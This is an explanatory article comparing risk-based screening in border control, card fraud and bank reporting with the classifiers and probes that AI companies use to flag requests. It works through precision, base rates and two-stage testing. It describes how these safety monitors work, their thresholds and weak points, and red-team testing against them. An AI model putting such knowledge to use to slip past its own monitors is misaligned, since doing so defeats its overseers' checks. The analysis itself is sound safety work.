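# What risk-based screening in fraud and border control teaches about AI safeguards triggered by flagged inputs

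## What are risk-based screening and triggered AI safeguards?

Risk-based screening means checking some people or transactions more closely than others because a rule or score rates them riskier. Airports, customs services, benefit agencies, card issuers and banks all rely on it because they handle far more cases than their staff could examine in full, and nearly all are innocent. Every case gets a quick check. The rule or score then produces a flag (banks usually call it an alert), which marks a case for a further step, such as a bag search or a phone call to the cardholder.

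Companies that run large AI models now screen the requests people send them in a similar way. A triggered safeguard is a protective step that an AI service takes only when it flags an input, an output or an account. The flag typically comes from a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless. Depending on the company and the case, the user may wait a few seconds longer, get a refusal, get an answer from a weaker model, lose the account or, rarely, be reported to the police.

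### One case through each screening system

The US airport checkpoint is the most familiar example of risk-based screening. *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* (Martonosi and Barnett, 2006) describes the procedure as it stood in the mid-2000s, and its outline has lasted. When a passenger checks in, a prescreening system labels her low or high risk. A low-risk passenger goes through primary screening, in which she walks through a metal detector and her carry-on bags are x-rayed. A high-risk passenger then also goes through secondary screening, a closer search of her clothing and belongings that can include a pat-down or a hand-held wand. Passengers who get this second search are called selectees, and they include some low-risk passengers whom the system picks at random.

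The prescreening system has changed several times. Airlines ran the first one, CAPPS (Computer Assisted Passenger Prescreening System), from the late 1990s on their own reservation data. The government planned a successor, CAPPS II, but dropped it in favor of Secure Flight. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had hoped to start Secure Flight by 2005, but it was still not running in February 2006. By the end of 2010, Secure Flight had replaced the airlines in matching passengers against watch lists. An airline now sends the TSA each passenger's full name, date of birth and gender before departure. The TSA compares these mainly with government watch lists, then tells the airline to issue an ordinary boarding pass, one with a selectee mark, or none.

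In the United States, Customs and Border Protection puts travelers arriving from abroad through a similar sequence. The airline sends its passenger list before the flight, and the agency's targeting software compares the names and bookings with watch lists, earlier violations and rules about suspicious travel patterns. At the primary booth, an officer checks the passport, asks a few questions and sees any flag from the software on a screen. The officer can refer a traveler to secondary inspection because of that flag or on judgment alone. There, other officers question the traveler at more length and may open the bags, x-ray them or bring a dog. Most referred travelers are released without penalty, but some are fined, refused entry or arrested, or have goods seized. Freight containers are screened the same way, using the importer's advance filing instead of a passenger list.

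Card payments are screened much faster. The shop's bank sends an authorization request through the card network to the bank that issued the card, and in a fraction of a second a model scores the payment on the amount, the merchant, the location, the device and the cardholder's usual spending. If the score is low, the payment goes through. If it is high, the issuer declines the payment, or holds it and asks the cardholder by message whether they made it. Benefit agencies screen claims in a similar way, but more slowly. Their software compares a claim with payroll, tax and address records, or gives it a fraud score. A flagged claim goes to a caseworker, who asks for documents and may hold the payment in the meantime. The claimant usually learns that the claim was flagged from the caseworker's letter, which need not mention a score.

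Banks also have to look for crimes committed by their own customers. US law requires financial institutions to file a currency transaction report (CTR) on any cash transaction above 10,000 dollars, suspicious or not, and a suspicious activity report (SAR) when they suspect a crime. Suppose a customer makes six cash deposits of 9,000 dollars within two weeks. No single deposit requires a CTR, but splitting cash to stay below the threshold is itself an offense, and a monitoring rule that looks for this pattern produces an alert. An analyst reviews the account's history and the customer's stated business, then either closes the alert with a note or passes it to an investigator. If the investigator concludes that the deposits are suspicious, the bank files a SAR with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), including a written account of who did what and when. The bank generally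 has 30 days from first detecting the facts to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The report goes into a database that investigators can search, and federal law forbids the bank to tell the customer about it. The account may well stay open. FinCEN received roughly 4.6 million SARs and 20.8 million CTRs in fiscal 2023.

### Four rates

All of these systems flag some cases and not others, and each case is either harmful or harmless, so there are four possible combinations. The counts below are invented and assume a system that screens 10,000 cases.

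| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all screened cases that are harmful or unlawful, here 100 in 10,000, or 1 percent. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the system flags, here 80 in 100, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 495 in 9,900, or 5 percent. Precision, which police and customs officers call the hit rate, is the share of flagged or searched cases that turn out to be harmful, here 80 in 575, or about 14 percent.

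People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are false. Both count the harmless cases that were flagged, but the false positive rate divides that count by all harmless cases (5 percent in the table), while the share of flags that are false divides it by all flagged cases (86 percent). The share of all cases that the system flags (5.75 percent here) is the easiest of the three to obtain, because an operator can calculate it from its own logs without knowing which cases were harmful.

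Flagging someone also doesn't guarantee catching them. Martonosi and Barnett distinguish the chance that prescreening selects a terrorist from the chance that the secondary search then finds the weapon. The detection rate as defined here measures only the first.

### One request through an AI safeguard

When a user asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, how a certain toxin acts on nerve cells, two separate mechanisms can stop an answer. Claude may refuse, because Anthropic trains it to decline some requests. Classifiers that run alongside the model can also end the exchange, regardless of what the model was about to write.

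Anthropic calls its main design of this kind Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts most tightly. Engineers use the rules to generate many artificial examples of harmful and harmless content, then train the classifiers on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. That version increased computation by 23.7 percent and refused 0.38 percent of requests from real users, or about one in 260.

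The system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026 has two stages. The first is a linear probe. As a language model works through a text it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word), and normally the software discards them once they have served their purpose. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

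z = w · a + b

Here a stands for the activations, w for the weights and b for a constant. A standard function then turns z into a probability that the exchange is harmful. During training, the researchers averaged z over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word could not cause a whole conversation to be classified as harmful. In operation, a running average serves the same purpose.

The probe adds little computation because the model has already done most of it. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the difference for Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model. A probe on all its layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier built on even a small language model needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

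If the probe's score for the toxin question stays below a threshold, the user gets the answer without further checks. If the score is above it, the exchange passes to a stronger classifier, which Anthropic trained from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier evaluates the question and answer together, since a passage can look harmless by itself and mean something else in context. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45, and refuses if the total is too high. Anthropic can set the first threshold low because a false alarm at that stage uses some extra computing but does not by itself block the answer.

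The researchers ran the system for a month from December 1, 2025, as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, meaning that it scored real requests without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, a stronger classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05 percent of all traffic. Per million exchanges, that is 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges would have been refused. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a computing overhead of roughly 1 percent on the traffic of another model, Claude Opus 4.0.

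The same announcement calls the step from 0.38 to 0.05 percent an 87 percent drop in refusals. How large the drop looks depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues also built their own version of the older design and measured it beside the newer ones:

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
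| Single classifier reading both sides of the exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small language model first | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first (the final system) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system's refusal rate is about a third lower than 0.073 percent, though two of the intermediate designs refused less than it does. The saving in computing is much larger and more certain than the reduction in refusals. The final system also did best when paid testers tried to get past it.

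The paper defines the 0.05 percent figure as the proportion of queries refused, while Anthropic's announcement describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries, which would be a false positive rate. The two rates are about the same only if almost none of the refused queries were harmful. The figure also applies only to one model and a classifier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it cannot be used as an estimate for safeguards that cover other subjects or set a different threshold.

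### Fallback to a weaker model

Anthropic's safeguards cover a much wider range of requests for its Claude Fable models, whose abilities in biology and cybersecurity it considers dangerous in the wrong hands. Refusing every question in that range would have made the models useless for many ordinary purposes, so Anthropic uses fallback, sending a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the weaker model can answer most people well enough but cannot give a malicious user as much help. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the classifier blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic accepted many false flags so that it could release the model weeks or months sooner, and it narrowed the classifier in August.

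Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes how this works as of December 2026 for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Classifiers check every request for offensive cybersecurity, much of the biology that could serve either medicine or weapons, and a narrow set of tasks in building advanced AI models. The toxin question might well fall in the second group. If so, Claude would rerun it on Opus 5, which handles flagged biology, chemistry and AI-development requests. Flagged cybersecurity requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it.

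The conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back, and the same safeguard may fire again if the original question is still in the conversation. The checks also cover everything the model takes in, including files, web search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a safeguard. Users can turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation and they choose what to do. Opus has its own safeguards and may also block the request. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning without switching to another model.

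For software developers who reach Claude through its programming interface (API), fallback to a weaker model is off unless they set it up. Without it, a flagged request returns a technically successful response marked as a refusal. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes the launch version, in which a developer could ask Anthropic's servers to retry automatically on Opus 4.8. If the block came before any text had appeared, a streamed answer began with the weaker model's words. Later turns in the same conversation could go straight to that model with no marker in the text, and the usage record was the reliable place to see which model had answered. The developer therefore decided whether users learned of the switch. At launch, a request blocked before any output cost nothing, but Anthropic now charges for such blocks in biology, AI development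 and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

### Extra checks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's approach is closer to a bank holding a card payment for review. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes two tiers that cover all conversations. A fast classifier first determines whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Anything it flags goes to a second model, which assigns the response to a threat type and blocks it if that type is high-risk. The first tier sorts by topic, whereas Anthropic's probe scores an exchange for harm from the start. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations, much as Anthropic's probe does. When one of them flags a response, the text stops appearing on the user's screen while a separate check confirms the danger or clears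 the answer.

To the user this looks like a delay, sometimes with a notice. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that such a notice does not necessarily mean the user has broken a rule. The response continues if it passes the check, and otherwise the product may withhold it. In June 2026, OpenAI also explained that, for the earlier GPT-5.6 models, many risky-looking requests in a short time could lead to extra checks on everything an account sent, whatever the subject. Users who did not want to wait could retry with a faster, less capable model. This resembles fallback, except that users chose the other model themselves instead of being switched to it silently.

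Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reports that the work informed the misuse probes now running in public versions of Gemini. Like Anthropic's researchers, Google's found that pairing a probe with a language-model classifier gives high accuracy with little compute. The public record is much less clear about how Gemini 4, the current generation, treats a request after a probe fires than about the equivalent steps at the other two companies.

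### When the flag attaches to a person

Besides screening single requests, companies add up an account's flags over time and assess the account as a whole. Under OpenAI's rules for GPT-6 Astra, an account that crosses a risk threshold goes to deeper automated review and in some cases to a person. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, widen the range of requests the model refuses, cut off access to the model's advanced biology or cybersecurity abilities, or suspend or ban the account. It may also invite the user to apply for vetted access, which gives lighter screening or wider capabilities to people whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

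On the API, one account may serve thousands of people. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that a whole organization can lose access to the most capable cybersecurity models if suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the organization labels each end user with a separate identifier, OpenAI may instead suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. The suspension lasts seven days, but customers who think it is a mistake can ask support to lift it sooner.

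OpenAI's process for handling threats of violence resembles the bank's. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff review it alongside the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation using structured risk criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The user need not have named a target, a method and a time. Statute requires banks to file SARs, whereas OpenAI sets and describes its own threshold for notifying the police.

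The table below compares the systems. The screening volumes are rounded US figures. The AI companies describe their coverage or the share of traffic affected but give no counts.

| What is screened | How many cases | What a flag triggers | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air passengers | More than 2 million a day | Secondary screening; for some watch-list matches, no boarding pass | The passenger, at check-in or the checkpoint |
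| Travelers arriving from abroad | About 1 million a day | Secondary inspection | The traveler, at once |
| Card payments | More than 150 billion a year | A decline, or a hold and a message to the cardholder | The cardholder, usually within minutes |
| Benefit claims | Varies by program | Caseworker review, a request for documents, sometimes a held payment | The claimant, usually by letter and often without the reason |
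| Bank transactions | About 4.6 million SARs and 20.8 million CTRs in fiscal 2023 | Analyst review, then possibly a SAR | Bank staff, FinCEN and investigators; the law forbids telling the customer |
| Claude exchanges under Constitutional Classifiers++ | All traffic; about 5.5% reach the second stage and 0.05% end in refusal | A stronger classifier, then possibly a refusal | The user, only if the system refuses |
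| Claude Fable requests | Every request | An answer from an Opus model, or an outright block | The user, by a notice in Anthropic's apps; on the API, the developer |
| GPT-6 Astra conversations | All conversations | A second check, sometimes with a pause, then release or a block | The user, who may see a delay or a notice |
| OpenAI accounts | Accounts above a risk threshold | Closer monitoring, restrictions, suspension or a ban; rarely, a report to police | OpenAI's reviewers, the user if access ends, and police where OpenAI sees imminent danger |

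## How often is a flag right when wrongdoing is rare?

When wrongdoing is rare, most flags fall on harmless cases, even if the classifier seldom makes a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless request in 2,000, and one request in a million is harmful. Out of a million requests, it produces about 500 false flags and, at best, one correct flag. The chance that a flag is right depends on how common harmful requests are as well as on the classifier, so the same classifier's flags can be mostly right on one service and almost never right on another.

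### Calculating precision

Call the base rate r, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f. Harmful cases that the system flags make up a share r × d of all cases, and harmless cases that it flags make up a share (1 − r) × f. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

This applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. In the previous section's invented screening system, precision was about 14 percent. If harmful cases were ten times rarer and nothing else changed, precision would fall to 1.6 percent.

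It is often easier to compare the correct flags with the false ones directly:

correct flags / false flags = r/(1 − r) × d/f

The factor d/f measures how many times more likely the system is to flag a harmful case than a harmless one. If a system already detects 80 percent of harmful cases, better detection can raise this ratio by at most a quarter, because d cannot exceed 100 percent. Cutting the false positive rate f to a tenth of its current value multiplies the ratio by ten. When wrongdoing is rare, precision therefore depends mostly on avoiding false positives.

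### A hypothetical AI safeguard

The table below applies the formula to an imaginary AI safeguard with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 0.05 percent. Only the base rate changes from row to row.

| Harmful exchanges per million | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 500 | 0.18% |
| 100 (one in 10,000) | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 1,000 (one in 1,000) | 900 | 500 | 64% |

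The false positive rate here comes from the 0.05 percent of traffic that Anthropic's two-stage system would have refused. The detection rate is an assumption. The closest thing to a measurement of it comes from about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers tried to extract weapons-related information. On these, Cunningham and colleagues found that their best probe, working alone, let about 1.4 percent of attacks succeed. Real malicious users may be less skilled than the testers or try things the testers did not, so this figure does not directly give a detection rate for ordinary traffic.

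The bigger gap is the base rate. Cunningham and colleagues report the share of exchanges that the system would have refused, but not the share that were harmful. The refusal rate does put an upper limit on the harmful share. If the system catches 90 percent of harmful exchanges and refuses 0.05 percent of all traffic, at most about 0.056 percent of exchanges, or one in 1,800, can be harmful. Every refusal would be correct at that limit, but nearly every refusal would be a mistake if one exchange in a million were harmful. The published refusal rate is compatible with both cases and anything in between.

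The base rate of wrongdoing also depends on whether one counts exchanges or accounts. A single malicious user may send dozens of harmful requests, and a harmless user may send thousands of ordinary ones, so the two rates can differ a good deal. A precision figure for refusing single exchanges therefore can't be carried over to banning accounts.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

Computer security has long had this problem. An intrusion detection system reads a computer network's activity logs and raises an alarm when something looks like a break-in. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) calculates how low the false positive rate would have to be for such alarms to be credible.

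Axelsson starts with a medical test that is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy ones. The disease affects one person in 10,000, so the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick, and a patient who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill. People commonly ignore how rare the disease is and put the chance close to 99 percent, which is the "base-rate fallacy" of the title.

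Axelsson then considers a small office network with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write about a million log records a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million are suspicious, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Detection rate | Precision |
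|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 100% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 2% |

Missing 30 percent of the intrusions lowers precision by only eight percentage points. Raising the false positive rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, which still sounds low, makes the alarms almost worthless. Axelsson concludes that an intrusion detection system is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, not its ability to recognize intrusions.

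Axelsson also compared this requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, so between one in ten and one in 1,000 of their alarms would have been correct. A few came close to the requirement, but Axelsson left open whether they would do as well outside the tests. In the largest test, sponsored by the US defense research agency DARPA, detection rates fell sharply for unfamiliar attacks.

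The figure of two intrusions a day was a guess, and Axelsson describes the probabilities as subjective. The argument holds only where harmful cases are rarer than false positives. Safeguards against weapons of mass destruction probably meet that condition. A safeguard against a common misuse, such as writing scam messages, might not, and its flags could be right much more often even if its classifier were no better.

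The same arithmetic makes the absence of a flag look more reassuring than it is. Almost every event in Axelsson's network is harmless, so an event without an alarm is harmless at least 99.998 percent of the time even if the detector catches nothing. For the same reason, classifying 99.9 percent of requests correctly is very weak evidence that a safeguard works.

### Passenger records and air cargo

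Precision is easier to measure where officials check each flag and record the result. European Union countries do this with passenger name records, the booking data that airlines hold about itineraries, payment, contact details and baggage. A unit in each country automatically compares the records with police databases and with set criteria, such as a route that is longer and more expensive than an ordinary traveler would choose. An official reviews every match before passing it to the police or another authority.

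In its judgment on this system (case C-817/19), the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) observed that the number of automated matches that proved incorrect on human review was "fairly substantial", amounting to "at least five out of six individuals identified" in 2018 and 2019. The underlying statistics, from the European Commission (2020), show that reviewers rejected 84 percent of matches in 2018 and 81 percent in 2019, so five in six (83 percent) is slightly too high for 2019.

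Newer German figures look better. The government supplied them in answers to parliamentary questions, which appear in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026).

| | Passengers flagged | Passed on after review | Share of flags upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | 0.25% | 0.04% | 16% |
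| EU, 2019 | 0.59% | 0.11% | 19% |
| Germany, 2024 | 0.14% | 0.06% | 42% |
| Germany, 2025 | 0.14% | 0.06% | 41% |

Germany's system flags a smaller share of passengers than the EU countries together did in 2018 and 2019, and its reviewers uphold a larger share of the flags. The two sets of figures are not fully comparable because Germany counts cases rather than individuals and counts frequent flyers more than once in its passenger total.

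The share of flags that are correct depends more on the definition of "correct" than on the country. In 2025 the German system processed data on about 177 million passengers and flagged 247,042 cases. Reviewers upheld 100,406 of them, or 41 percent, which means only that the booking matched an entry in a police database or a suspicious pattern. In 12,819 cases, about 5 percent of the flags, officers met the passenger, confirmed that this was the person in the alert and acted on it. For some of these alerts, the police only had to establish where someone was. Arrests followed in 1,556 cases, or 0.6 percent of the flags. The 5 percent figure is a minimum, because the government has not evaluated the outcomes of another 76,204 referrals, which concerned wanted objects rather than people.

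One system in one year thus had a precision of 41, 5 or 0.6 percent, depending on what counted as a correct flag. An AI company must similarly choose whether to count a refusal as correct if the request broke the company's rules, if the user had harmful intentions, or only if the answer would have helped someone cause harm. The first definition will give by far the highest figure and is the only one that reviewers can normally check from the text alone.

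The comparison with AI is also limited because about 98 percent of the German flags in 2025 came from database matches, in which the police were already looking for the person or object. Only 4,615 came from patterns of suspicious travel, and the government does not report separately how many of those flags reviewers upheld. An AI classifier works much more like these patterns than like a database match, so the 41 percent is weak evidence about how often a classifier's flags would be right.

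In US air cargo, wrongdoing is rarer still. Before loading a shipment bound for the United States, an airline sends Customs and Border Protection (CBP) six pieces of information, including the shipper's and recipient's names and a description of the goods. CBP's targeting software checks these mainly for signs of concealed explosives and other weapons. According to FreightWaves' *Audit recommends enhancements for DHS air cargo security programs*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that the software selects less than 0.5 percent of shipments for manual review. CBP temporarily held 0.0001 percent. It is not entirely clear whether the second figure is a share of all shipments. If it is, CBP held one shipment in a million and reviewed up to 5,000 for each one it held.

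At the time of the audit, CBP had never had to order an airline not to load a shipment. If only a bomb counts as a correct flag, the observed precision was zero. CBP says compliance is high because most shipments come from known, high-volume shippers. Deterrence or missed threats could also explain it, and the number of holds isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Flags also need follow-up to be useful. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reviewed a random sample of 309 shipments that CBP had referred as high-risk in fiscal years 2017 and 2018. Airlines had not fully resolved 138 of those referrals, or 45 percent, before the cargo left for the United States. More precise flagging would not have made the flights carrying those 138 shipments more secure.

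### When a flag that is usually wrong is worth acting on

Although most matches from passenger screening were wrong, the Court of Justice held that false positives limited the system's suitability but did not make it unsuitable, because it had already identified passengers who posed a risk. The system's suitability depended essentially on the human check that followed. The Commission viewed the same numbers more favorably, presenting the small share of passengers referred to the authorities as evidence that the system was well targeted.

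Whether a given precision is good enough depends on what the flag triggers. Let p be the probability that a flagged case is harmful, b the loss that acting on a correct flag averts, and c the cost of acting on a wrong one. Acting has an expected benefit of p × b and an expected cost of (1 − p) × c. The benefit is larger when

p > c / (b + c)

If a wrong flag causes only a small loss compared with the loss a correct one prevents, even a very low probability of harm is enough to justify acting on the flag. The next table uses invented values for these losses, in arbitrary units, to compare three responses by an AI company with the two lower precision figures from the hypothetical safeguard.

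| Response | Cost if wrong (c) | Loss averted if right (b) | Required probability | Worth it at 0.18%? | Worth it at 15%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback to a weaker model | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Suspending the account | 100 | 2,000 | 4.8% | No | Yes |
| Reporting the user to the police | 5,000 | 10,000 | 33% | No | No |

With these numbers, a flag that is right 15 percent of the time justifies giving the user a weaker model's answer but not calling the police. A correct police report averts ten times as much harm as a correct fallback, but the harm a police investigation does to an innocent person outweighs that difference. By this reasoning, Anthropic's broad biology classifier for Fable 5 is easier to defend than if every flag had led to a refusal, because the fallback still gave most people a usable answer.

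*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma as Axelsson: when few users are hackers, acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. As a middle option, it proposes waiting-time policies, which set how long to wait before responding to an alarm. Waiting allows more evidence to accumulate, but a real intruder may do damage in the meantime. Waiting therefore makes more sense before banning a user or reporting them to the police than before blocking an answer about making a weapon, because the company cannot take the answer back once the user has read it.

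The hardest quantity to estimate is b, the loss that the response averts. Suppose an attack would cost 10 billion dollars, and refusing a harmful request prevents such an attack in one case in a million. Then b is 10,000 dollars. If a wrong refusal costs a researcher the equivalent of 10 dollars in lost time, the required probability is about 0.1 percent. Using the full 10 billion dollars as b would make the required probability practically zero, which would justify flagging almost anything. If the user could easily find the same information elsewhere, b would be smaller and the required probability higher. These numbers are made up, and real estimates could differ from one another by factors of thousands. The formula doesn't settle the dispute, but it identifies the two quantities that people disagree about.

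### The weakest flags

The rule applies to each additional flag, not to the average. Suppose a strict setting flags 100 exchanges, 30 of them harmful, and a looser one flags 1,000, 40 of them harmful. The looser setting's average precision is 4 percent, but its 900 additional flags catch only ten more harmful exchanges, a precision of 1.1 percent.

If acting on a flag is worthwhile only when the probability of wrongdoing is above 2 percent, the strict setting is the better choice, even though the loose setting's flags exceed that threshold on average. A 2 percent threshold means that b is 49 times c, so the strict setting yields a net benefit of 1,400c (30 correct flags worth 49c each, minus c for each of the 70 wrong ones), while the loose setting yields only 1,000c. The company would do better to stop loosening the classifier once the next group of flags has less than a 2 percent chance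 of being right.

This can be written in terms of the detection and false positive rates. If loosening a classifier raises the detection rate by Δd and the false positive rate by Δf, the change is worthwhile when

Δd / Δf > (1 − r)/r × c/b

If the base rate is one in 10,000 and a wrong flag does a thousandth of the harm that a correct one prevents, the right-hand side is about 10. Each increase of 0.01 percentage points in the false positive rate must then come with an increase of at least 0.1 percentage points in the detection rate. At a base rate of one in a million, the detection rate would have to rise by at least 10 percentage points.

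A system with very low overall precision may still have a small group of high-scoring flags that are usually right, and these could justify a stronger response than the rest. The German and EU totals and Anthropic's 0.05 percent refusal rate can't be used to identify such a group, because each combines the strongest flags with the weakest. To apply the rule, an outsider would need the precision of flags at different score levels.

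### Adding a second test

A screener can raise precision without changing the first test by checking its flags with another one. If the two tests make their mistakes independently and a case must fail both, the detection rates multiply, and so do the false positive rates:

precision = r·d₁·d₂ / (r·d₁·d₂ + (1 − r)·f₁·f₂)

Suppose the hypothetical AI safeguard is built this way. Its first stage detects 95 percent of harmful exchanges and flags 5.5 percent of harmless ones. Its second stage detects 95 percent and wrongly flags 0.9 percent of what reaches it. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a million exchanges would go through the system as follows.

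| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 95 | 54,995 | 0.17% |
| Flagged by both stages | 90 | 495 | 15% |

The second stage raises precision from 0.17 percent to 15 percent, mostly by clearing harmless exchanges. It also wrongly clears about five of the 95 harmful exchanges that the first stage caught, in addition to the five that the first stage missed. When a case must fail every test to be flagged, each added test loses some harmful cases.

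The gain in precision depends on how independent the two stages' mistakes are. A harmless question about nerve toxins may contain the same technical words as a harmful one, and both stages may react to those words. If the second stage wrongly flagged 5 percent of the harmless exchanges that reached it, instead of 0.9 percent, it would produce about 2,750 false flags and precision would be about 3 percent. The relevant false positive rate for the second stage is its rate on exchanges the first stage has flagged, which can be much higher than its rate on ordinary traffic.

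Anthropic's evidence on this point is encouraging but incomplete. Cunningham and colleagues compared different classifiers' scores on the same attack attempts and found that the probe's scores were less correlated with those of the classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 than two language-model classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. The researchers had set every system to refuse 0.1 percent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so the improvement did not come from refusing more of them.

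However, the correlations come from attack attempts, so they mainly show that the two classifiers tend to miss different attacks. Precision depends on whether they also make different mistakes on harmless requests. Used alone, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, which suggests that a disproportionate share of the exchanges it escalates come from people doing legitimate science. The most important figure for these users is how many of those exchanges the second stage clears, and the overall refusal rate does not show it.

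Unlike the simple two-test model, Anthropic's system adds the weighted scores of the probe and the classifier, so a very high probe score can make up for a middling classifier score. This catches some cases that a strict requirement for two separate flags would miss. An exchange that the probe doesn't escalate still never reaches the classifier.

A human reviewer is another kind of second test, and can also wrongly clear true matches. German officials rejected 146,636 of the flagged passenger cases in 2025, and the government's figures do not include how many of those rejections were mistakes. If reviewers wrongly cleared even a few percent of the true matches, the 41 percent figure would look no worse.

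Repeated flags on one account add less evidence when they share a cause. In the hypothetical safeguard, a harmful exchange is 1,800 times as likely to trigger a flag as a harmless one. If one account in a million were malicious, and two flags on the same account were independent, the chance that the account was malicious would rise from 0.18 percent after the first flag to about 76 percent after the second. But a virologist who triggers one false flag will probably trigger another the next day for the same reason, so the second flag adds little evidence. A company that treated the flags as independent would ban many of the researchers its classifier wrongly flags.

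## Does selecting by risk catch more than selecting at random?

If each person passes a checkpoint only once, selecting by risk catches more wrongdoers than the same number of random checks whenever the risk score's precision is higher than the base rate, which is the precision of random checks. A score can be far better than chance even when most of the people it flags are harmless. In the invented system that screens 10,000 cases, 80 of the 575 flagged cases were harmful, while 575 random checks would catch about six.

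Selecting by risk loses some of its advantage when the same people come through repeatedly and nobody records who has already passed a search. The people with the highest scores are then searched over and over, though nearly all of them are innocent. Under some assumptions, this wastes so many searches that selecting by risk catches no more than selecting at random.

### Press's square-root rule

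Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, considers a population of N people, exactly one of whom is a wrongdoer. Press assumes that the authorities know each person's exact probability of being the wrongdoer. They check one person at a time and always recognize the wrongdoer when they check the right person. They keep no record of whom they have cleared, so they may check the same person more than once. Press's main example is the airport checkpoint.

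Let pᵢ be the probability that person i is the wrongdoer, and qᵢ the probability that any given check falls on that person. Reaching person i then takes 1/qᵢ checks on average. Averaged over everyone who might be the wrongdoer, the expected number of checks is

μ = p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + … + p_N/q_N

Under uniform sampling, every q is 1/N and μ is N. If the authorities instead check people in proportion to their risk, each q equals the corresponding p, so every term in the sum is 1. The total is again N, so checking in proportion to risk does no better than uniform sampling, even when the authorities know everyone's risk perfectly.

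A better allocation makes qᵢ proportional to the square root of pᵢ, which minimizes the average search. A small increase in qᵢ shortens the average search by pᵢ/qᵢ² per unit added. At the optimum this gain must be the same for everyone, since otherwise the authorities could shorten the search further by moving checks from one person to another. In an example from Scientific American's *Face Value*, someone nine times as likely as the average traveler to be a terrorist should get three times as many screenings.

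The table illustrates this with an invented population of 100, in which ten people are each nine times as likely to be the wrongdoer as each of the other 90. The wrongdoer is therefore equally likely to be in either group.

| Strategy | Average checks if the wrongdoer is one of the ten | Average checks if one of the 90 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| In proportion to risk | 20 | 180 | 100 |
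| In proportion to the square root of risk | 40 | 120 | 80 |
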